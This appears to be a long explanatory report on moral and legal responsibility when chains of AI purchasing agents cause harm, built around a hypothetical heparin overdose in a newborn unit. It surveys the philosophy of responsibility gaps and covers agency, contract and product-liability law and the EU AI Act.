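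The hospital should therefore practise stopping the chain. During a test order, the IT lead can press the stop button at an unannounced moment, count the agents still active a minute later, and check whether the practice supplier received an order anyway. The exercise should also include calls to the real supplier's emergency number, during office hours and at night, to find out whether anyone who answers can hold a delivery.

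## Deciding who is morally answerable when no one person qualifies

Suppose the hospital looked for one person who understood its purchasing chain, expected to answer for it and could stop it, but found nobody. Strong heparin has now reached the newborn unit, and a baby has received an overdose. The parents want to know who is responsible. The pharmacist asked for the right drug, the wholesaler had an ordinary policy on substitutes, and no human chose the strength the warehouse shipped.

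Andreas Matthias gave this kind of problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The argument has three steps:

1. People are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So neither of them is responsible for that behaviour.

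*Instrumental Robots* reports that most writers on the subject agree that the machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't be answerable in place of the people involved. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The agents in the heparin order probably don't learn while they work, since a language model's internal settings usually stay fixed after training. They are still hard to predict, because each agent responds to text that another agent has just written. The second step therefore still holds, with a small change.

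The first step is weaker, since the hospital could have foreseen that an agent might drop a safety requirement, even if not exactly how. If nobody at the hospital ever tested for this, some of its staff may be to blame in the ordinary way. Matthias's argument is strongest if everyone was careful. That would be the case if the hospital had banned substitutes and tested the chain thoroughly, the wholesaler had agreed to respect such bans, and the agents had still lost the ban on this one order.

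### Many hands, and agents between them

Part of the problem is older than AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought it better to ask what each official had caused, and whether that official had acted knowingly and freely. He thought it a mistake simply to blame the person at the top or the organisation as a whole.

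Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures by many people. Nissenbaum also warned that people are tempted to blame the computer and stop looking for a person who is responsible. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), Porter, Ryan and colleagues call AI an "exacerbated case" of many hands.

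*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* makes a similar point with the legend of the Golem, a clay servant that a rabbi brings to life. The Golem has one maker, but an AI system has engineers, data curators, executives, purchasing staff, regulators and users. The paper argues that responsibility gaps come from fragmented institutions and have little to do with puzzles about whether the machine is an agent.

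A chain of agents fragments responsibility further. Officials in a ministry share an employer and can all be questioned in one inquiry, while the pharmacist, the wholesaler's programmers and the warehouse manager have no common superior and may never have heard of each other. Agents may also choose who takes part. Here a subagent picked the wholesaler, so no person decided that these people would jointly supply a newborn unit.

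Agents also replace people in the middle of the chain. When clerks handled such orders, each handover went through someone who could wonder why a newborn unit was getting strong vials, and the parents could question that person later. With agents, fewer people handle the order, and those who remain are further from the decision. Shapira and colleagues found that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. They leave open whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the agent or the organisation that deployed it.

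### Four different gaps

The parents may want several things when they ask who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the responsibility gap is at least four connected problems.

| Gap | What is missing | In the heparin case | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care | Clear duties set beforehand, so that neglecting one is a fault |
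| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the conduct to those it affected | The pharmacist can't tell the parents why the strength changed | Access to the records, and time and training to understand them |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can get from public bodies | A health inspector can't see the warehouse company's records | A right to obtain records from every company, and an independent inquiry |
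| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duties to others, and able and motivated to fulfil them | The wholesaler's programmers don't think of newborns as their concern | Training, contact between the companies, and authority to stop an order |

Fixing one gap does not fix the others. If the hospital found and dismissed a culprit, the inspector still could not read the warehouse's records, and perfect records would not make a programmer think about newborns. If everyone was careful, the culpability gap may not need fixing, since it could only be filled by blaming an innocent person.

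Closing one gap can make another worse. A hospital might close the moral accountability gap by telling the pharmacist to explain every automated order to families. SmarterArticles describes a field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić of workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology who had to justify decisions made by AI. Workers who no longer learned anything from giving these explanations tended to come under pressure to go along with the AI. A pharmacist under that pressure would be less likely to catch the next mistake.

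In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, hospital staff thought agents could take over routine tasks but expected to remain responsible for monitoring them and dealing with the consequences. If an agent saves the pharmacist an hour of ordering, the pharmacist may therefore need some of that hour to check the agent's work. If the hospital gives the whole hour to other work, it creates a gap in active responsibility.

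Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise people who treat the problem as hopeless, people who dismiss it, and people who expect a single legal or technical tool to solve it. They propose designing the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control. This is sensible advice for preventing an overdose, but it doesn't settle what anyone owes the parents if one happens.

### Whether there is a gap at all

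In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks people who worry about responsibility gaps to explain more clearly when a gap occurs and why it would be bad. The heparin order shows why the first explanation is needed, because there is no gap in culpability if somebody neglected an obvious precaution. The parents can more easily answer the second question. Even if the lack of a culprit had no bad effects on anyone's future conduct, they would still have good reason to want an explanation from someone involved.

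Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to include new kinds of technology. The hospital can correct the subagent, restrict it or stop using it, and people do some of the same things to a colleague who makes a serious mistake. But these measures don't give the parents what a responsible colleague could, such as an honest account of what mattered to that colleague at the time. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can't be morally responsible at all, because they can't choose to act otherwise.

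Extending responsibility to machines could also let people escape blame. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that people confuse two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers mean that a system runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition mean that a rational being can give itself moral law. Blaming an accident on the system's autonomy obscures the role of the people who set its permissions and chose to deploy it. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of a 29-expert panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panelist, Simon Chesterman, warned that people may shrug off what an agent does on a model's recommendation.

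John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Sometimes every option involves a serious moral loss, and the person who has to choose may carry the guilt for years. Handing the choice to a machine can spare them that. If two newborn units needed the last box of weak heparin, an agent could allocate it, and no pharmacist would have to live with refusing one of them.

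This argument doesn't cover the overdose. Sending strong vials to newborns wasn't the lesser of two evils, and nobody who knew the facts would have done it. Even with the last box, somebody has to choose the rule the agent follows, and parents on the ward that didn't get the box could reasonably ask that person to defend it. An agent might also make such a choice without anyone noticing that there was one to make.

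### Whether the real problem is control

According to *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023), there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, as some accidents are, or the blame belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. What matters is closing the control gap, a concept Baum and colleagues take from this paper. If a machine's risk is unacceptable, people should fix the machine or stop using it.

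This view is useful to the hospital mainly because it applies before anyone is hurt. It also lets the hospital compare the chain with human clerks. If the clerks send the wrong strength once in 1,000 orders and the chain does so once in 50,000, it would be odd to go back to the clerks only because a clerk is easier to blame.

But the problem of many hands can arise here too. Suppose each of the five systems in the heparin order introduces a wrong strength once in 10,000 orders. Each company might find its own rate acceptable, but the whole chain would fail about once in 2,000 orders. Nobody sees the total unless someone is responsible for adding up the risks, and the newborns who bear them have no say in what counts as acceptable. Even an acceptable risk will sometimes lead to an overdose, and the hospital would then owe the parents more than an assurance that the risk was acceptable.

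### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harms from AI usually have too many responsible people, not too few. Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can properly ask a person to give their reasons for what they did. A person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
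- The person had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Neither clause mentions fault. Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver was careful and isn't to blame, but drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, so the child's parents may ask this driver to explain what happened. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It differs from strict liability in law, which concerns punishment and compensation.

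The case for answerability without fault draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, a lorry driver who accidentally kills a child can't undo the death, but can acknowledge it, explain what happened and assure the family that their child's life mattered. Dismissing the death as bad luck would insult them. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive, and that most philosophers don't recognise answerability without fault as genuine responsibility.

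In the heparin case, many people meet both clauses. The request left out the newborn unit, the weak vials were out of stock, the wholesaler's policy allowed substitutes, and a nurse gave the dose. Probably none of these alone would have caused the overdose. Kiener requires only a partial contribution. Porter and colleagues likewise count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient.

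Adding contributors does not reduce each person's responsibility. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie to be divided among them. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot, neither is excused by the other's involvement. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's obligation to answer, and may be a reason to question somebody else first, but it does not remove the obligation.

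People aren't answerable for a harm just because something they made would have caused it later. If a faulty overnight program would have sent the same strong vials a few hours later, its designers should fix the program, but they aren't answerable for this overdose because the program played no part in it.

Kiener admits that abundance creates a dilemma, because calling every contributor to account is impractical but singling out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. For the parents, having fifty people who each owe them an answer may be little better than having none, especially if each person refers them to someone else.

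One solution is for someone to take responsibility voluntarily. On Kiener's account, doing so gives others permission to single out a party that was already answerable. The hospital could promise its patients in advance that it will answer for everything its purchasing chain does, and then collect explanations from its suppliers itself. That would be fair to the parents, who chose neither the wholesaler nor its software, and the hospital is in a better position than they are to ask.

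### Owing an answer without being at fault

Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, apply strict moral answerability to people who delegate to AI agents. On their view, the principal owes reasons for a harm within the scope of their role even if their instructions and checks were beyond criticism.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. When the subagent dropped the ban on substitutes, the pharmacist may have been on another ward and unable to act. Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions also counts. The pharmacist and the hospital knew that a wrong drug can kill, and they had the chance to set limits, test the agents and choose suppliers beforehand. Taking such precautions is itself a way of responding to the danger, so the opportunity existed even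 if nobody could have foreseen this particular failure.

An answer doesn't have to be a confession. The hospital might reply to the parents in any of these ways:

- Justification: "Our precautions were adequate, and these were our reasons for them."
- Excuse: "We should have prevented this, but we could not reasonably have known that the wholesaler's agent might ignore a ban."
- Exemption: "This harm was outside what we had a duty to guard against."
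- Denial: "The vial came from old stock on the ward, and this order had nothing to do with it."
- Acknowledgement: "We have no good answer, and we are sorry."

The exemption plainly wouldn't work for a hospital, though it might for the company that drove the van. If the hospital can neither justify its conduct nor excuse it, the parents may then blame it. The hospital owes a reply regardless of luck, but luck can affect which reply is available, because an agenda written in good faith may miss the one consideration that mattered.

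Baum and colleagues add that people with standing to demand an answer keep that standing even when nobody can reconstruct what the agents did. For example, if the hospital tells the parents that the wholesaler keeps no logs, the parents can still ask why the hospital bought newborns' heparin from such a wholesaler.

A hospital could still technically meet this duty with a prepared statement. Baum and colleagues recognise that affected people need resources as well as standing to contest an explanation. The parents might need an independent pharmacist to tell them whether the hospital's precautions were adequate.

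### How far down the chain the duty reaches

Baum and colleagues set aside chains with several principals, but their reasoning suggests how to extend the account to them. For each party that contributed to the harm, one can ask whether its role included guarding against this type of harm and whether it had an earlier chance to do so.

| Party | Duty to guard against the wrong strength? | Earlier chance to take precautions |
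|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Yes | Could forbid other strengths, but not change the wholesaler's software |
| Hospital management | Yes | Could test the chain, choose suppliers and have staff check deliveries |
| Provider of the hospital's AI model | Only a general duty to guard against agents losing instructions | Could test for such losses and warn customers |
| Wholesaler | Yes, because it sells medicines | Could require a person to confirm any change of strength |
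| Warehouse company | Yes, for matching products to orders | Could compare the boxes with the original order |
| Carrier | No | Could not see the strength |

On this test, answerability doesn't fade with distance. The warehouse company is at the fourth hop, but it has more to answer for than the provider of the AI model, which was involved from the first. The carrier physically contributed as much as anyone but owes the parents almost nothing. The duty ends where roles and opportunities end, which may be at the second hop in one chain and the tenth in another.

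Kiener might count more parties as answerable, on the assumption that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against its normal risks. That seems right for a company that makes purchasing agents. It is less convincing for a firm that rents out computers without knowing what runs on them, since its staff could tell the parents nothing useful.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a way to keep the search from going on forever. At certain points in a chain, called "liability firebreaks", an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent can't accept moral responsibility, so the company that runs it would have to make the commitment. The wholesaler could promise to answer to the hospital for the warehouse as well as for itself. The warehouse would still be answerable,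 but the hospital would need to approach only one company.

### The responsibility cascade

SmarterArticles describes a conceptual framework, published in the journal *Digital Society* in 2026, in which a "responsibility cascade" is the gradual loss of moral responsibility across the steps of an agentic workflow. In such a workflow, one model might draft a plan, another might retrieve data, and a tool might carry out a transaction.

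It is doubtful that moral responsibility shrinks with each delegation. If every step removed a fifth of it, only about a third would remain after five steps, and a company could escape nearly all responsibility by adding subagents. Kiener's argument against treating responsibility as a pie to be divided explains why that can't be right. The hospital has the same duty to its newborns however many systems the order passes through.

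The metaphor works better as a description of people's knowledge, control and sense of duty, which can shrink from one step to the next. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how this may happen in software teams where agents write code, automatic checks test parts of it, and a person gives formal approval. As the volume grows, that person understands less of what they approve. The paper argues that more automation makes this worse, and that organisations should either redesign who decides what or make people responsible for whole batches or systems.

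Both accounts are arguments about mechanisms, so they can't establish how much of the sense of duty is lost at each handoff in a given hospital's supply chain. The hospital could learn something about this by asking staff at every company which harms they would expect to answer for. If the pharmacist mentions newborns, the wholesaler's manager mentions customers and the warehouse staff mention only late deliveries, the sense of duty has been lost before the point where the substitution happens. The remedy would be to restore it there, for instance by telling the warehouse staff what the weak vials are for.

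### Whether this is fair to small users

A large hospital can test its agents and bargain with its suppliers. A village clinic with one pharmacist may rent a ready-made purchasing agent from a large provider, accept the provider's standard terms and have no way to see how the agent works. The clinic also has a duty to protect its patients from the wrong strength of heparin, so it is answerable too.

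Current terms of service make the clinic's position worse. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) finds that the terms it examined treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, so the user is responsible for the output however much the agent did alone. The paper recommends distinguishing between responsibility for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying it out and putting the result into use. Under this scheme, the clinic might answer for deciding to order heparin, and the provider for how its agent turned that decision into a purchase.

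Opinions differ about how much responsibility the user should bear. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the agent as a stand-in for its designer's intent and says the agent should protect the user from harm, but gives the user "final responsibility" for using the chain at all. Hu and colleagues consider the end user's share negligible unless the user authorised the action beforehand or was warned of the risk.

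The clinic chose to use the agent, which gives the first view some support, but that choice is a real precaution only if the clinic knows what it is choosing. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) says effective oversight requires knowing the system's abilities and limits, seeing enough of its actions, controlling its behaviour, and being able to step in before a small error becomes serious. Current practice often relies on users for safety without giving them the authority or resources to provide it, which risks making them what the report calls "liability sponges".

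The provider is also much more likely to discover a rare fault. Suppose its agent gets the strength wrong once in 100,000 orders and serves 10,000 clinics that each place 500 orders a year. An average clinic would see one mistake in 200 years, while the provider could find 50 every year. The clinic can't learn about the danger from experience, so it has little reason to take the right precaution unless the provider reports the fault.

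It can still be fair to ask the clinic for an answer, because someone can be answerable without being to blame. The pharmacist could explain why the clinic used an agent, what the provider had disclosed about it and whether anyone checked the delivery. That explanation might fully justify what the clinic did. It would be unfair for the pharmacist to face the family alone while the provider points to its terms of service. If responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, a user can accept it without reducing the provider's share, and the provider still owes the family its own explanation of how it designed, tested and described the agent.

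Even the smallest clinic can follow Baum and colleagues' advice to put off high-risk uses. If the provider won't disclose how often its agent changes an order, the pharmacist can order bandages through the agent and heparin by telephone.

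## Dividing legal liability among users, deployers and suppliers

The law can make someone pay for a harm even if nobody meets the tracing condition. For example, an employer usually has to pay for an employee's careless driving, even if the employer wasn't there. This helps the family of the baby who received the overdose, because they don't have to find one person who understood all five systems in the heparin order. But a rule that ensures someone always pays may put liability on a person who could have done nothing about the harm. Each rule should therefore be checked for whether it assigns liability by control, to those who could have prevented the harm, or merely by proximity, to whoever is closest to the victim or easiest to find. This matters for safety as well as fairness, because liability encourages precautions only if it falls on someone able to take them.

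### Agency law and subagents

Agency law deals with people who act for others, such as a buyer who places orders for a shop. If the buyer stays within the authority the shop gave them, the orders bind the shop. Software can't be an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a non-binding summary of case law that American courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Courts seem likely to keep this view. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, they will ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent authorised the agent's actions.

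The Restatement's rule for human subagents is still a useful model. An agent may appoint a subagent only with the principal's authority, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Suppose the hospital hires a purchasing firm, which passes the heparin order to a freelance buyer. If the freelancer carelessly orders the wrong strength, the hospital can claim from the purchasing firm and doesn't have to pursue the freelancer. The rule places liability on the party with control, in this case the purchasing firm, which chose the freelancer, gave the instructions and could have checked the order.

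The analogy fails when software replaces the purchasing firm. The hospital's purchasing agent owns nothing and can't have legal obligations, so it can't be held liable for the subagent it starts. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, identifies the same problem with "agentic wallets", which can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do. The hospital also runs both agents, so it would be suing itself if it brought a claim against the delegating agent. To apply the rule, a court would have to replace each agent with the company that runs it.

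Even then, the rule wouldn't cover the hop where the heparin order went wrong. The wholesaler is a seller acting in its own interest, and the hospital never appointed it as an agent. It therefore doesn't have a legal agent's duty to put the hospital's interests first, and owes the hospital only what the contract and the general law require.

However, a software company can become its customers' legal agent if its product takes over their decisions. In a case against Workday, which sells software for personnel departments, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling means that a vendor could be directly liable, though it didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated. Here too, liability depends on control, since a provider whose product chooses a hospital's drugs has more influence over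 the result than one whose product only displays a catalogue.

The principal's permission may not be enough either. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against a Perplexity AI shopping agent that had been logging in to users' Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. By June the case was before an appeals court, so the hospital would be wise to get each supplier's written consent before its agents place orders.

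### Contracts that no person has read

If the hospital's orchestrator orders tubing from the supplier's sales agent and no human reads the order, the two companies probably still have a contract. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) has a similar rule, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

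Both laws date from a time when such programs followed fixed instructions. They settle whether a contract can exist, but offer little guidance for cases where an agent misunderstands what its principal wanted. The 1999 act does let an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with a company's program, if the program offered no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. This protects a person who types 40 instead of 4, but not a hospital whose own agent ordered the wrong tubing from another agent.

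The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. Under an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it.

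Suppose the orchestrator ordered four million tubes instead of 4,000. The supplier should have realised that no hospital wanted so many, so under the optional provision it couldn't insist on payment. But the order for T-220 looked normal, and the hospital would have to pay for it.

Without that exception, the hospital has to pay simply because it used the agent, so responsibility falls on the party closest to the agent. This is still a sensible starting point, because the supplier can't investigate how every customer's agent reached its decision, while the hospital can at least choose the agent, limit its budget and check its orders.

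### Companies that blame their software

Air Canada tried to avoid this result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an early case that a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

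Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning bases liability on control. Air Canada ran both the chatbot and the page with the correct policy, and a passenger had no reason to trust one more than the other.

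California has since written a similar idea into law with AB 316. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signing in October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

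The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The statute doesn't make anyone liable, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. In California, the wholesaler could not say "the agent did it by itself", but it could say that the hospital should have checked the delivery. The hospital could blame the wholesaler's policy, and both could blame the warehouse company.

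Those remaining arguments also make control relevant to the decision again, since a court will usually consider what each company could have foreseen and prevented. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct which counts as reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards settle, so a hospital that skips testing its chain of agents in 2026 may find this harder to defend in 2028.

### Duties under the AI Act

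The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission publishes the text article by article, and four of the articles bear directly on delegation:

- *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how they worked.
- *Article 14* requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. It must also help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much.
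- *Article 25* covers the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers of models, tools and services on the information and technical access it needs from them.
- *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

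Articles 14 and 26 come close to the tracing condition because they require someone who can understand the system and has the power to stop it. But they apply to one system at a time. A hospital could comply fully for its own purchasing agent while nobody understood the wholesaler's agents. Its duty to keep logs would also cover only its own logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists identifying risks and monitoring operation among the purposes of logging, but the text doesn't specifically require recording handovers between agents.

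Article 25 reaches further, though it also assumes a fairly simple supply chain. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, points out that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles suggest. If the hospital's system were high-risk, the article would clearly cover the company that supplies its price tool. It is less clear whether it would cover the wholesaler's sales agent, which the hospital's system contacts but which isn't part of that system.

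These duties probably wouldn't apply to most purchasing agents. The high-risk category mainly covers listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system intended solely for efficiency, convenience or automation doesn't perform a safety function. An agent that reorders heparin could therefore fall outside the category even though its mistakes can be fatal.

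The hospital could bring itself into the high-risk category by modifying the agent to rank emergency patients, which is a listed use. Article 25 would then treat the hospital as the provider and give it a provider's duties. The original provider would have to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair if the hospital ignored a genuine warning, but providers could easily put the same sentence in every contract.

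None of these high-risk duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that the July amendment postponed them for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. According to the amending regulation, late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision caused the compliance problems. Even when the duties apply, authorities will enforce them mainly through fines, which don't compensate the family.

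Singapore has taken a lighter approach with the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit what agents can do and access, set checkpoints for human approval, and allocate responsibilities among the parties inside and outside the organisation. These recommendations tie responsibility to control, but they give an injured person no new legal claim. A court might still use the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

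### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), may give the family its best chance of compensation without proving fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or first use from that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. If the wholesaler has used the same warehouse agent since 2025, the family would probably have to rely on the old rules.

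The new directive explicitly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its foreseeable interaction with other connected products. The strong heparin was not defective, because it matched its label. But the family could argue that the warehouse agent was defective, because it changed the strength of a dangerous drug without asking anyone.

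A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the wholesaler could be liable if it built the agent itself. A hospital that deploys an agent might also count as its manufacturer if it combined a rented model with its own instructions and tools.

The directive mostly assigns liability to whoever has control over the product. A manufacturer that can still update its software can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. A component maker, such as the supplier of the language model, is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the larger product or in the instructions it received. That exemption makes sense, but it may leave the family arguing about whether the model or its configuration caused the error. Rossini (2026) considers liability gaps for AI agents especially serious when they involve model developers, in *When AI Agents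 Act, Who Answers?*.

If a manufacturer outside the EU has no importer or authorised representative there, a company that stores and dispatches its product can be liable. A warehouse operator might have to pay for harm caused by a faulty program in an infusion pump that it only packed and shipped. The rule gives an injured patient someone in the EU to claim from, but the operator could not have corrected the program. Its main protection is to check, before accepting the goods, whether the manufacturer has a representative in the EU.

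The directive also affects what companies do with their logs. A family that presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The defendant has to disclose only evidence it has, which might tempt a company to keep no logs. But the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the family shows that what it has to prove is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The technical complexity of a chain of agents could easily count as such a difficulty.

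A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A manufacturer would find it hard to use this defence for an agent that drops safety requirements, because researchers published several studies of this problem in 2026.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury and damage to private property. So the hospital can't use it to recover the 18,400 euros it spent on latex tubing. A patient who has an allergic reaction could claim if the agent that chose the tubing was defective.

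People who want to sue a careless user of AI, rather than a manufacturer, must rely on national law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, which it formally withdrew that October. A family that blames the hospital for running an untested chain may therefore have an easier case in one member state than in another.

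### Claims along a chain of contracts

Most disputes between the companies will depend on their contracts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how liability could move through a chain in which A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. A has no contract with C, so it can't hold C liable under one. If C's work causes A a loss, A claims from B, and B claims from C. B is responsible for verifying C's work before using it, and can't excuse itself by blaming C.

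In the heparin order, the hospital would claim from the wholesaler, which would claim from the warehouse company. This chain of claims resembles the rule for human subagents but also applies between buyers and sellers. It gives the wholesaler a reason to choose its warehouse carefully and check what leaves it.

Contracts determine who pays, however, and that may not be the party that had control. If the wholesaler promised the hospital not to substitute products but gave the warehouse company permission to do so, the wholesaler pays the hospital and recovers nothing from the warehouse company. That result seems right, since the wholesaler created the conflict. But if the hospital's contract permits substitution, the hospital may have no claim, even if the warehouse company could have prevented the overdose with one simple check.

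Contracts also don't bind outsiders. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that when businesses and vendors divide liability between themselves, the division doesn't bind consumers or regulators. The family can sue the warehouse company for negligence without a contract with it. The hospital may find this harder, because many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Liability would be simpler to divide if the chain had a liability firebreak, a point where a company either accepts liability for everything further down the chain or has its agent stop and request new authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter firebreaks for tasks that are hard to reverse. The handoff from the hospital to the wholesaler would be a good place for one, since the wholesaler can select and supervise the warehouse and the hospital can't.

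If the wholesaler accepts the liability, it will presumably charge for the risk, so the hospital might pay a little more for each box of heparin. But the wholesaler would also have a financial reason to reduce the risk, and it could still try to recover its losses from the warehouse company under their contract.

The other option would have stopped the heparin order when the weak vials ran out. The pharmacist would have been asked about the stronger vials and could have refused them. But if every approval also moves liability back to the hospital, the wholesaler has a reason to ask for approval as often as possible. A tired pharmacist who clicks "yes" would then take on the risk without any real control over it. The contract should specify that an approval covers only the change described in the request, and that the wholesaler remains liable for everything else.

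### Splitting a 50,000-euro loss

Suppose the baby recovers after a long stay in intensive care, and the family's losses come to 50,000 euros. A court finds the hospital 40% at fault because nobody checked the delivery. The wholesaler is also 40% at fault because it agreed to a ban on substitutes but never entered it in its system. The warehouse company is 20% at fault because it let its agent change the strength of a drug without checking the original order. The pharmacist probably pays nothing personally, since employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

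The result depends on which rule applies:

- Separate shares: each company owes the family only its own percentage.
- Joint and several liability: the family can collect the full amount from any of the three, which can then recover the others' shares from them.
- Contract chain: the hospital pays the family, claims the full amount from the wholesaler, and the wholesaler claims it from the warehouse company. Both suppliers had promised to cover any loss if the wrong strength left the warehouse.

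The table shows what each company ends up paying. In the rows with a cap, the hospital's contract caps the wholesaler's liability to the hospital at 10,000 euros. In the rows with an insolvency, the wholesaler can neither pay nor collect anything.

| Rule | Situation | Hospital | Wholesaler | Warehouse company | Family's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | Everyone can pay | €20,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
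| Separate shares | Cap | €20,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Separate shares | Wholesaler insolvent | €20,000 | €0 | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| Joint and several | Everyone can pay | €20,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Joint and several | Cap; family collects from the hospital | €30,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Joint and several | Wholesaler insolvent | €33,333 | €0 | €16,667 | €0 |
| Contract chain | Everyone can pay | €0 | €0 | €50,000 | €0 |
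| Contract chain | Cap | €40,000 | €0 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Contract chain | Wholesaler insolvent | €50,000 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

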